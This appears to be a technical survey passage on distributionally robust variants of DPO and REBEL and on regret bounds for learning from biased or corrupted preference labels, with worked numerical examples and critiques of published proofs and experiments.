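Xu and colleagues analyse log-linear policies with feature vectors no longer than 1 and parameter vectors no longer than B. They also require coverage: under every distribution in the ball, the average of ddᵀ, where d is the feature difference between the two responses, must have no eigenvalue below some λ > 0. Let θ_rob be the best robust parameters for unlimited data and θ̂ those learned from n comparisons. For WDPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

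$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{rob}}\|^2\le\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

$$\gamma=\beta^2\sigma(4\beta B)\,\sigma(-4\beta B),\qquad K=\log\big(1+e^{4\beta B}\big).$$

The bound on the distance itself falls as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons instead of four times. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close the gap.

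The constants are large. With β = 0.1, B = 10, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the squared distance stays above 400 until n reaches about 9.5 million. Any two permitted parameter vectors are already within a squared distance of 400, so the bound is uninformative for smaller n. The bound for KLDPO also contains a factor of e^(L/(2τ)), where L is the largest possible loss and τ is the lowest permitted temperature. In the same example, L is 4.02, so setting τ to 0.1 makes this factor about 500 million.

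Sahu and Wells improved the analysis with DRO-REBEL, a family of online methods that replace the DPO loss with a regression. They build on REBEL, which other researchers introduced in 2024. In each round, REBEL draws two responses from the current policy π_t, obtains their rewards, and minimizes

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

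If the first response's reward is 0.85 higher than the second's, an exact fit raises the log-odds of the first over the second by 0.85η. DRO-REBEL minimizes the worst-case average of the loss for this fit over distributions in a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball around the round's data.

The squared loss makes the problem easier because its curvature is the same at every score, whereas the curvature of DPO's logistic loss shrinks as scores grow. In the example above, γ depends on the curvature at the largest possible score, which is 14 times smaller than at zero.

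Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the proofs for WDPO and KLDPO. Those proofs show that the estimated loss is close to the true loss for any parameter values fixed in advance, then apply this result to θ̂, which depends on the data. Applying it to θ̂ requires a bound that holds for all parameter values at once. With such a bound, the squared distance depends on the number of parameters, d, and is of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors.

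A second argument improves this rate. If the robust loss has curvature m, the slower proof uses the inequality

$$\frac m2\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{rob}}\|^2\le\text{gap in loss}\lesssim\sqrt{d/n}.$$

For the Wasserstein ball, Sahu and Wells instead compare gradients at θ_rob:

$$m\,\|\hat\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{rob}}\|\le\text{error in the gradient}\lesssim\sqrt{d/n}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a squared distance of order d/n, the usual rate for non-robust estimation. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the slower rate is 0.1 and the faster one is 0.01, ignoring constants. A different proof gives the same rate for the KL ball but also assumes that the rewards contain some noise. For chi-squared, Sahu and Wells prove only the slower rate. They also list the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO in their introduction, but in their conclusion they treat it as a conjecture for DPO-type losses.

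The coverage assumption is harder to meet online, because it must hold for the policy in every round. If the two responses in the earlier example have features 1 and 0, the coverage constant is the share of pairs that contain both responses. This share falls from 0.5 at the reference policy to about 0.0004 when the policy picks the better response 99.98% of the time. The faster Wasserstein bound divides by the square of this constant, so the bound grows by a factor of more than a million.

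All these rates measure the distance to θ_rob, which depends on both the labeller and the ball. Sahu and Wells allow errors in the rewards but assume they average to zero for each pair of responses. If a reward model adds a bonus for length and the policy can represent length, the regression fits the bonus perfectly. The remaining errors then show no trace of the bias, so reweighting based on them cannot correct it. The bias also builds up, because each round measures change from the previous policy rather than from a fixed reference. With η = 0.01, a persistent error of 1 in a reward gap adds 0.4 to the log-odds over 40 rounds.

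### From the theorems to the code

The theorems concern exact solutions of the worst-case problems, but the algorithms approximate them. The gradient penalty is accurate when the radius shrinks as 1/√n, but Xu and colleagues use fixed penalty weights of 0.005 and 0.01. Text consists of discrete tokens, so Sahu and Wells take the gradient with respect to the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. Following Xu and colleagues, they also replace the root-mean-square gradient with the squared gradient of each example. They justify this by the inequality √x ≤ x, which holds only when x is at least 1. The replacement makes the penalty ten times smaller than in the theory if every gradient has length 0.1, and ten times larger if every gradient has length 10.

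For the KL ball, the code fixes the temperature instead of the radius, so the radius varies with the spread of the losses. At the start of training every DPO loss is log 2, so all weights are equal and the radius is effectively zero. In the four-comparison example with τ = 1, the weights have a KL divergence of 0.079 from equal weights, and halving the gaps between the losses reduces this to 0.019. The code also calculates the weights within each batch. Xu and colleagues use temperatures as low as 0.005, at which a comparison gets 55 times the weight of another whose loss is only 0.02 lower.

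The chi-squared algorithm has a more serious problem. Sahu and Wells derive it using half the divergence defined above, so the factor 1 + ρ in the formula should become 1 + 2ρ, but their paper has 2ρ. With 2ρ and a radius below one half, the expression keeps falling as u falls, so it has no minimum. Their description of the code repeats this formula and says the code searches a finite list of values for u. If the code does this, it picks the lowest value on the list for every radius below one half, and the radius has no effect on the relative weights. The good results for this method below may still be genuine, but in that case they would not be results for the stated ball. The simpler formula, with the average and the standard deviation, is correct.

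### Letting only the labels move

Kim, Verma and colleagues argue that balls around the whole data distribution make training too cautious. The adversary can put weight on prompts and responses that almost never occur, so training must improve the policy there instead of on typical data. Suppose 1% of the prompts are gibberish with a loss of 2.0 and the rest have a loss of 0.6. With τ = 0.5, KL weighting raises the gibberish from 1% to 14% of the total weight.

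Their other reason is that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, so uncertainty about these falls as data accumulate. This uncertainty matters even less in iterative training, which keeps producing new responses. Errors in preferences, however, remain no matter how much data developers collect. The argument is a good one when training is online and the labeller is imperfect, but it is weaker when a model's future users will ask different questions from those in training, which is one of the changes that the larger balls can cover.

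Their method, DPO-PRO (DPO with Preference Robustness), therefore keeps the prompts and responses fixed and puts a chi-squared ball around each label. If the labeller picks the first response with probability q and the adversary changes this to p, the divergence is

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q}+\frac{(p-q)^2}{1-q}=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

Keeping it below r limits the change in the probability to √(r q(1 − q)), the allowance for annotator disagreement from the previous section. As with the pointwise set, the loss is linear in p and the two possible losses differ by β|h|. The robust loss on one comparison is therefore

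$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\sqrt{r\,q(1-q)}\;\beta\,|h|,$$

as long as the interval stays between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues' penalty, ρβ|h|, has a constant ρ in place of the square root. DPO-PRO's formula is also exact, and computing it adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

The next table compares the fitted preferences for one pair of responses. It uses ρ = 0.075 and r = 0.0225, which allow the same change when preferences are evenly split.

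| Labeller's preference | Fitted with a uniform radius | Fitted with DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| 0.90 | 0.825 | 0.855 |
| 0.99 | 0.915 | 0.975 |

The two penalties differ mainly on strong preferences, where DPO-PRO follows the labeller more closely.

TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, uses separate balls for labels, prompts and groups of users. The label ball produces a penalty on the score βh, the prompt ball perturbs the prompt's embedding in the most harmful direction, and the group ball gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. The method is offline because it assumes a fixed set of response pairs. The distance between the learned and the ideal robust parameters falls as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons in the smallest group. A small group can therefore limit the guarantee however large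 the dataset is. Jian and Yang report that TPO matches or outperforms DPO and other robust variants under several kinds of shift.

### Tests with a changed mixture of preferences

Some of the experiments below train on one mixture of preferences and test on another, some test on a different measure or different labellers, and some flip labels at random. Li and colleagues add a known style bias to the labeller, but none of these experiments adds a known bias of any kind.

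The simplest mixture test uses GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a reward model that scores text for emotions. Xu and colleagues generated training labels from a reward that weighted *fear* at 0.9 and *anger* at 0.1. They then evaluated the policies at different values of α, the weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as α rose, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed steady and scored higher under the shift.

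Sahu and Wells ran the same test with 40 rounds of training and 64 new pairs in each round. REBEL deteriorated in much the same way as DPO, and the three robust forms of REBEL did better than WDPO and KLDPO. The chi-squared form was the most stable.

In one sense this is a test of misspecification, because the labels systematically differ from the preferences at evaluation. But the stability of a score is not evidence of quality. When the evaluation reward is a weighted average of the two emotions, a policy's average reward is

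$$\alpha A+(1-\alpha)F,$$

where A and F are its average scores for anger and fear. A policy has a flat line whenever A = F, even if it has learned to express neither emotion. The height of the line matters more. The training labels also contain almost no information in favour of anger, so a robust method cannot learn that preference from them. It can only avoid committing too strongly to fear.

A larger mixture test uses ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs for qualities such as honesty and coherence. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on labels from pairs of these outputs, then evaluated it on five measures, three of which they had not used in training. WDPO and KLDPO beat DPO on all five measures in each of three training set-ups.

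In one of those set-ups, the labels came from correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the evaluation measures. The robust methods therefore beat DPO even on the qualities it was trained to improve. Protection against a shift cannot explain that result. A more likely explanation is that DPO overfitted during its four passes through the data. ArmoRM also supplied both the training labels and the evaluation scores, so the evaluation would not reveal errors common to all its outputs.

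### Tests with different measures and labellers

Xu and colleagues also trained Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score, pairing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten responses they generated for each prompt. They tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks with checkable answers. The table shows three of them. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MATH contains competition problems, and MuSR tests reasoning over several steps.

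| Model | Method | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | DPO, two passes | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| | WDPO, penalty weight 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| | KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| | WDPO, penalty weight 0.005 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
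| | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO has large advantages on IFEval and, for the two larger models, on MATH. On the 8B model, it does worse than DPO on MuSR, and the two methods' scores on the other three benchmarks differ by at most 0.04. Xu and colleagues did not run WDPO on the 8B model because it required too much computation.

The table does not include scores for the models before preference training, so it does not show whether KLDPO added ability or only lost less of it than DPO did. The second explanation is plausible because all three models were already instruction-tuned, and it fits the earlier calculation, in which a low temperature has the same effect as a much larger β. These benchmarks measure side effects of training on an imperfect reward, not agreement with an ideal preference oracle.

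Sahu and Wells come closer to testing the labeller. They also trained on ArmoRM's choices for prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, but tested the policies on human choices in HH-RLHF. A policy "wins" a comparison if its log-ratio score for the chosen response against the rejected one is positive. A policy with random scores would win half the time.

| Method | Win rate, Llama 1B | Win rate, Llama 8B |
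|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein DRO-REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL DRO-REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-squared DRO-REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

Every robust method beats its ordinary counterpart, by between 1.3 and 3.5 percentage points, with reported uncertainties of about 1.1 to 1.6 points. The results are consistent across two model sizes, so the effect is likely real, though small.

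In this test, the training labeller differs systematically from the people whose choices are used for evaluation, but the test does not show how large the difference is or which comparisons it affects. The prompts also change, so the robust methods may be coping better with new prompts rather than with a wrong labeller. The measure covers only responses that already existed, so it cannot detect a policy that exploits the reward model by writing something new, which is the main danger in online training.

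### Tests with flipped labels

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by training Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback with corrupted labels. They used the Bradley–Terry probabilities of a reward model, Eurus-7B, as the ideal oracle, and flipped these probabilities at rates of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 to produce the training labels. The next table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's preferred response, as judged first by Eurus-7B and then by GPT-4o-mini.

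| Method | Eurus, no flips | Eurus, 0.3 | Eurus, 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, no flips | GPT-4o-mini, 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.03 | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, r = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

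In Kim and colleagues' figures, DPO and Dr. DPO both do better than all three versions of DPO-PRO at a flip rate of 0.3 when the reward model is the judge. This contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level under that judge. GPT-4o-mini also ranks Dr. DPO first at a flip rate of 0.3. DPO-PRO clearly leads only at a flip rate of 0.6.

A flip rate of 0.6 is an unusual kind of noise because it reverses the majority preference on every comparison, though only by a small margin. An ideal preference of 0.90, for example, becomes 0.42. Developers who checked a sample of the labels would probably notice the errors.

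The best response to such a labeller is to ignore it, and DPO-PRO with r = 0.1 does almost exactly that. After the flips, every preference lies between 0.40 and 0.60, and the method allows for an error of at least 0.155 in that range. The interval around each preference therefore contains 0.5, so no policy can have a lower worst-case loss than the reference policy. The method's score of 24.1% is probably close to that of the model before preference training, which the comparison omits. If so, DPO scored 21.8% because it learned from reversed labels. Robust SAIL at its full radius provides the same kind of protection as DPO-PRO does here.

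The second test comes from a maternal health programme in India run by the charity ARMMAN, whose staff can phone only a limited number of mothers each week. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritize young and low-income beneficiaries" into a reward function, which a planning algorithm uses to allocate the calls. Kim and colleagues collected 9,500 comparisons of reward functions for 190 instructions and estimated q by having GPT-4o-mini judge each comparison ten times. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with r = 0.1, and GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting allocations with those from the training data.

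| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| 0.3 | 45.0% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

DPO-PRO has the lowest win rate with clean labels and the highest with noisy ones. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, reports that DPO-PRO performs about as well as an earlier system that repeatedly revises its reward functions through simulation, with much less computation per use.

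The rise from 35.3% to 63.9% is hard to attribute to robustness. Flipping labels at a rate of 0.3 removes information from them, so a robust method should lose less than DPO does, but it should not improve by 29 points. Dr. DPO also improves, by 15 points. Variation between training runs or in the judge's verdicts may account for much of the difference, and repeated runs with new random seeds would show how much.

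## What a biased labeller must cost: regret bounds

*Regret* is the total value a method loses over a training run compared with the best policy. Bounds on regret address how much any method must lose when its labels deviate from the ideal oracle. The experiments so far don't show this because they only compare training methods with one another.

### A budget for the total error

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a run of K episodes. In each episode, the learner chooses a policy and generates one response with it and another with a fixed reference policy. M sources, which may be people or models, then each label the pair. Let p_k^id be the ideal probability that the learner's response beats the reference response in episode k, and p_k^m the probability that source m picks it. The errors of each source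 must stay within a cumulative budget ω:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m-p_k^{\mathrm{id}}\big|\le\omega\quad\text{for every source } m.$$

The value of a policy is the ideal probability that its response beats the reference policy's. If the best policy would win 60% of the time and the current one wins 56%, the episode adds 0.04 to the regret.

Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order √(K/M) + ω, and prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of √(K/M) and ω. The two bounds match in K, M and ω, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. Both bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the upper bound also grows with the complexity of the reward functions considered.

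The term √(K/M) comes from chance variation in the labels. Distinguishing a win rate of 0.5 + Δ from 0.5 takes about 1/Δ² labels. With K = 10,000 and M = 4, the learner gets 40,000 labels, so it cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than about 0.005. Missing a gap of that size in every episode gives a regret of 10,000 × 0.005 = 50, which equals √(K/M).

### Two ideal oracles with the same labels

The proof that ω is unavoidable uses two ideal oracles that no algorithm can tell apart. In this version, K = 10,000 and ω = 500.

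| Response | Win rate against reference, oracle 1 | Win rate against reference, oracle 2 | Labels in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The labels are coin flips whichever oracle is correct, so they don't indicate whether A or B is better. Any algorithm therefore picks the worse response in half of the episodes, averaged over the two oracles. Each such choice adds 0.05 to the regret, so the average regret is 250, or ω/2, and the regret is at least that high under one of the two oracles.

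The regret doubles if the labeller errs on both responses in opposite directions. Suppose the ideal win rates are 0.55 and 0.45, in an unknown order, and the labels are still coin flips. Every probability is off by 0.05, which again uses the budget of 500, but a wrong choice now adds 0.10 to the regret, so the average regret is 500. With 20 responses, one of which wins 55% of the time and the rest 45%, choosing blindly gives an average regret of 0.095 per episode.

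In general, a pointwise radius of ρ can force a loss of almost 2ρ per episode. It need not force more, because a learner who knew the nominal win rates exactly and always picked the highest would lose at most 2ρ. These limits apply to every training method, whatever penalty it uses.

### A fixed error over a long run

A constant error of ρ per comparison uses a budget of ω = ρK, which grows faster than √(K/M). The next table uses ρ = 0.05 and sets all constants to one.

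| Episodes K | Sources M | √(K/M) | ω | Sum divided by K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.1000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 50 | 500 | 0.0550 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 500 | 0.0510 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.0505 |

The two terms are equal at K = 1/(ρ²M), which is 100 episodes for four sources. Beyond that point, the labeller's bias matters more than chance, and the average regret settles near 0.05 instead of falling to zero. Raising the number of annotators from 4 to 100 hardly helps if they share the bias. Annotators with opposite biases would help, because their errors cancel when the learner averages the labels, but the worst-case bound does not account for this. AI judges often err on the same prompts, so developers should not count on much cancellation.

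Strategic labellers are a different problem. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single labeller who misreports preferences can pull existing methods arbitrarily far from the policy that is best for the labellers as a group. They also prove that, with k labellers, any method that removes the incentive to misreport does k times worse than the optimal policy in the worst case.

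The budget counts only errors on the comparisons that occur, so ρK is an upper limit. In Li and colleagues' style-bias experiment, the largest possible error per comparison was 0.075, but the average was probably nearer 0.013, so the total over 10,000 comparisons would be about 130 instead of 750.

However, Shi and colleagues require the budget to hold for every sequence of policies the learner might run. In the earlier example of a flattering answer, comparisons between two responses from the reference policy would use about 120 of the budget over 10,000 episodes, while a policy that always flatters would use about 6,100.

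### Treating the labels as correct

Shi and colleagues also consider a learner that pools all the labels, fits them by ordinary least squares, and allows only for chance variation when exploring. They state that its regret can reach the order of min(ω√K, K). For K = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, ω√K is 5,000, while √(K/M) + ω is 100. For ω = 500, the minimum is K, so the learner can lose a fixed share of the achievable value in every episode.

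Their proof cites earlier work for its central step and does not construct the damaging labels. A small example shows how the damage can arise. A learner adds a bonus of √(log K/n) to each response's observed win rate, where n is the number of times it has tried that response, and picks the response with the higher total. The bonus allows for chance variation and makes the learner more likely to retry responses it has rarely tried.

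Suppose K = 10,000, response A has an ideal win rate of 0.9, and B has one of 0.6. A single labeller rejects A in its first 26 comparisons and labels everything correctly from then on. A's total is then 0 + √(9.21/26) = 0.595. B's total almost certainly stays above 0.6, so the learner never tries A again. The labeller's errors add up to at most 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, but the regret is about 0.3 × 9,974, or nearly 3,000. As K increases, the errors needed to make the learner abandon A grow only with log K, while the regret grows in proportion to K.

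With four labellers who share the fault, the learner becomes confident sooner and drops A after seven comparisons. Each labeller's errors then total only 6.3.

A learner who knows the budget can avoid this by adding 23.4/n to the bonus. A's total then almost certainly stays above 0.9, so the learner keeps returning to A until the correct labels outweigh the false ones. It stops choosing B after about 235 tries, which gives a regret of about 70.

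### How weighting keeps the cost additive

A larger bonus works well in that example because the learner estimates each response separately. When responses share features, an error about one affects the estimates for others. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for numerical rewards. (In a contextual bandit, a learner repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action and receives feedback on that action alone.) If the errors in the rewards total C, the standard analysis widens the uncertainty by C everywhere, which adds a term of order C√K to the regret bound.

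Their remedy is to give less weight to observations that would have a large influence on the estimate. Let u measure how uncertain the current estimate is about a new observation. The weight is

$$w=\min\{1,\;a/u\},\qquad a\approx\sqrt d/C,$$

where d is the number of features. With d = 100 and C = 50, a is 0.2. An observation unlike any earlier one has u = 1 and gets a weight of 0.2. One that resembles the equivalent of 24 earlier observations at full weight has u = 1/√25 = 0.2 and gets a weight of 1.

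An error of size c moves the estimate by at most c·w·u, which never exceeds c·a. All the errors together therefore move it by at most C·a = √d, about as much as chance variation does. The regret is at most of the order of this uncertainty, √d, times the sum of the exploration bonuses. Observations at full weight contribute about √(dK) to that sum, and the others about d/a = C√d. Multiplying by √d gives

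$$d\sqrt K+dC.$$

The errors now add to the regret instead of multiplying it. The rule does not try to identify wrong rewards, since the weight depends on the action and not on the reward that follows. Soft-Trim-K, a variant of Trim-K by Yang and colleagues, also does not try to identify errors. It keeps every pair but gives less weight to those whose flips would do the most damage.

Shi and colleagues adapt the weighting to comparisons and combine it with two other parts. The first is optimistic planning, in which the algorithm estimates each candidate policy's win rate against the reference policy, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and runs the policy with the highest total. If that policy is poor, the new comparisons reduce the bonus that raised its total.

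The other part is subsampling, in which the algorithm keeps each past comparison with a probability that depends on how much it helps to distinguish between candidate reward functions. A comparison kept with probability 0.1 counts ten times, so the expected total stays the same. Subsampling keeps the bonus from depending on the whole history in a way too complicated to analyse, but it does not protect against wrong labels.

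### When nobody knows the budget

Developers must give these algorithms an upper limit on the total error. If the actual error exceeds this limit, Shi and colleagues guarantee only that the regret is at most K, the number of episodes, which is true of any algorithm. They suggest a default limit of √(K/M). For K = 10,000 and M = 4, this is 50, or an average error of 0.005 per comparison. With the same M and a million episodes, it allows an average error of only 0.0005.

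A better algorithm cannot remove the problem. He et al. prove that if an algorithm's regret with correct rewards is at most R, then errors totalling about R/d can make its regret proportional to K. An algorithm that is nearly optimal with correct rewards, with R of order d√K, can therefore have regret proportional to K once the errors total on the order of √K. To tolerate more errors, it must explore more, which increases its regret even when the rewards are correct.

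This result assumes that the adversary sees the learner's choice before corrupting the feedback. If the adversary must commit before seeing that choice, known methods can adapt to an unknown corruption budget. A biased labeller resembles the harder case, because it reads both responses before it errs.

### Results on corrupted comparisons

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner picks two actions and learns only which one won. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) studied this problem with corrupted labels, a fixed list of actions, and an adversary who does not see which pair the learner picks. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, allow the context to change. Their adversary sees the pair and the true label, and can flip up to C labels. Their algorithm uses weights like those of He and colleagues and has regret of order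 (d√T + dC)/κ over T rounds. They also prove a matching lower bound.

Here κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope at probability p is p(1 − p), so 1/κ is about 21 if preference probabilities can reach 0.95 and about 101 if they can reach 0.99. For this model, Di and colleagues remove κ from the √T term but not from the C term, because the adversary can concentrate its flips on comparisons where the slope is small.

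Other papers extend these results. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) proves a regret bound with an additive corruption term for numerical rewards that are not linear in known features. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) allows labels to arrive late. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) compares each episode with a fixed reference, as Shi and colleagues do, but measures performance by the average over the worst fraction s of outcomes. With s = 0.1, the regret term for chance variation grows by a factor of about 3 and the term for flipped labels by a factor of 10.

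Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, set no budget and let preferences change arbitrarily between episodes. They score each option by its chance of beating a random opponent, which makes sense even when preferences are cyclic. Their regret grows as T^(2/3), and they prove that this rate is the best possible. At T = 10,000, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. But they judge the learner by the same preferences that generate the labels, so their result covers changing preferences but not wrong labellers.

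| Work | Feedback | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Numerical rewards, total error C | d√T + dC |
| Di and colleagues | Comparisons, C flips | (d√T + dC)/κ |
| Oh | Comparisons, C flips, delay term D | d(√T + C + D) |
| Ni and Lai | Comparisons, C flips, worst share s of outcomes | (d/κ)(√(T/s) + C/s) |
| Shi and colleagues | Comparisons, M sources, total error ω each | d√(T/M) + dω |
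| Tsuchiya and colleagues | Comparisons, changing preferences | T^(2/3) |

The bound in the row for Shi and colleagues holds for a linear reward and known transitions, meaning the learner knows how its actions change the situation. With unknown transitions, the bound gains a term of order √T that does not shrink as M grows, because more labels on the same pair give no further information about the environment.

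Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that an attacker can steer an online learner to a chosen suboptimal policy by corrupting only a small amount of feedback. They also give a defence that withstands any attacker whose corruption stays within a known limit.

### What carries over to language models

Language models easily satisfy one assumption, that the transitions are known. Apart from the choice of prompt, each new state is the text so far plus the token the model just wrote.

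Unlike SAIL, the method of Shi and colleagues compares each response with one from a fixed reference policy, which keeps the labels informative. In the earlier example with two possible responses, half of the pairs then contain two different responses, however concentrated the policy becomes. With on-policy pairs, the share is one in 2,400 at the KL-regularized optimum.

The bounds also assume that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions. For linear rewards with d features, labelling errors add a term of order dω to the regret bound. With an error of 0.05 per comparison, dω exceeds K once d is above 20, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Algorithms cited by He and colleagues reduce d to √d when the error is the same size in every round, but even √d·ω exceeds K once d is above 400. A language model has far more than 400 parameters, though the effective number of features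 may be smaller.

Computation is probably the largest obstacle. Optimistic planning requires searching all policies for the one with the highest estimate plus bonus, and Shi and colleagues assume a routine that can do this. They point out that the subproblems are convex in the linear case and suggest approximate routines for other cases. They report no experiments.

### Regret and stationary points

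R-SCGD, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, uses ordinary gradient steps and is much easier to run, but its guarantee of near-stationarity does not limit regret. In the two-response example, with a perfect labeller who prefers the better response with probability 0.7, always giving the better response wins 60% of comparisons with the reference policy, and always giving the worse one wins 40%. At the minimum of the SAIL loss, the policy gives the better response 81% of the time and wins 56.2% of comparisons, so its regret is 0.038 per episode. At the bad stationary point, θ = −10, regret is 0.20 per episode, the largest possible in this example, or 2,000 over 10,000 episodes.

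A regret bound rules out such an outcome in a long enough run with accurate labels. Developers can also get a final policy by picking one of the K policies at random, and its expected shortfall is the total regret divided by K.

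## Guarding reward or regret instead of prediction loss

The worst-case objective of Li and colleagues guards against high prediction loss. The reference policy's loss is log 2 under every labeller, so a wrong labeller cannot raise it, however poor the policy's answers are. Developers can instead guard the policy's reward or its regret, which here means how much less reward it earns on a single prompt than the best policy for the same rewards. Even with the same uncertainty set, these three targets can select three different policies.

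### Three targets for one uncertainty set

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and developers do not know whether users want detail or brevity.

| Response | Reward if users want detail | Reward if users want brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 5 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.5 |
| Brief | 1 | 1 |

The reference policy gives each response with probability 1/3, and training compares every pair equally often. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model under one of the two columns, and β = 0.1.

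| What developers protect | Detailed / medium / brief | Reward if detail | Reward if brevity | Worst-case regret | Worst-case prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 33% / 33% / 33% | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.693 |
| Reward | 0% / 0% / 100% | 1 | 1 | 4 | unlimited |
| Regret | 70% / 20% / 10% | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.719 |

Worst-case prediction loss selects the reference policy. Labels from users who want detail pull the policy towards detailed answers, and labels from users who want brevity pull it towards brief ones. If the two losses are weighted 29% and 71%, the pulls cancel and the weighted average is lowest at the reference policy. Any policy with different preferences has a loss above log 2, the reference policy's loss, in at least one case.

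Worst-case reward selects the brief answer, which earns 1 whatever users want. This guards against a loss of at most 1 and gives up 4 if users want detail. Worst-case regret weighs these two amounts against each other. It settles where the policy is 0.8 short of the best reward in both cases. (Other mixtures with the same average rewards, such as 80% detailed and 20% brief, do equally well.)

Worst-case reward also depends on the overall level of the rewards in each column, which comparisons cannot reveal. Adding 5 to every reward in the brevity column changes no preference probability, but the policy with the highest worst-case reward then always gives the detailed answer. The other two choices stay the same. Measuring reward relative to the reference policy removes this dependence. In this example, no policy can then guarantee a gain over the reference policy, which is again among the best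 choices.

Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on responses that the policy never gives. Suppose developers add a one-word answer with a reward of −10 if users want detail and 3 if they want brevity. The regret-minimizing policy never uses it, but the policy's average reward if users want detail falls from 4.2 to 2.6. The new answer raises the highest possible reward if users want brevity, so the policy has to give brief answers more often to limit its regret in that case. A language model has an enormous number of possible responses, and the best one under some plausible reward may be one that nobody has examined.

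### Pessimism about the reward

Pessimistic methods maximize the lowest reward that is compatible with the data. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response y its own allowance κ(y) for error in its estimated reward. The worst case lowers every reward by its allowance, so the KL-regularized solution becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

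This is the ordinary solution multiplied by e^(−κ/β) and renormalized. Developers can therefore apply the correction to a finished DPO model without retraining it. An allowance that is equal for all responses to a prompt cancels out.

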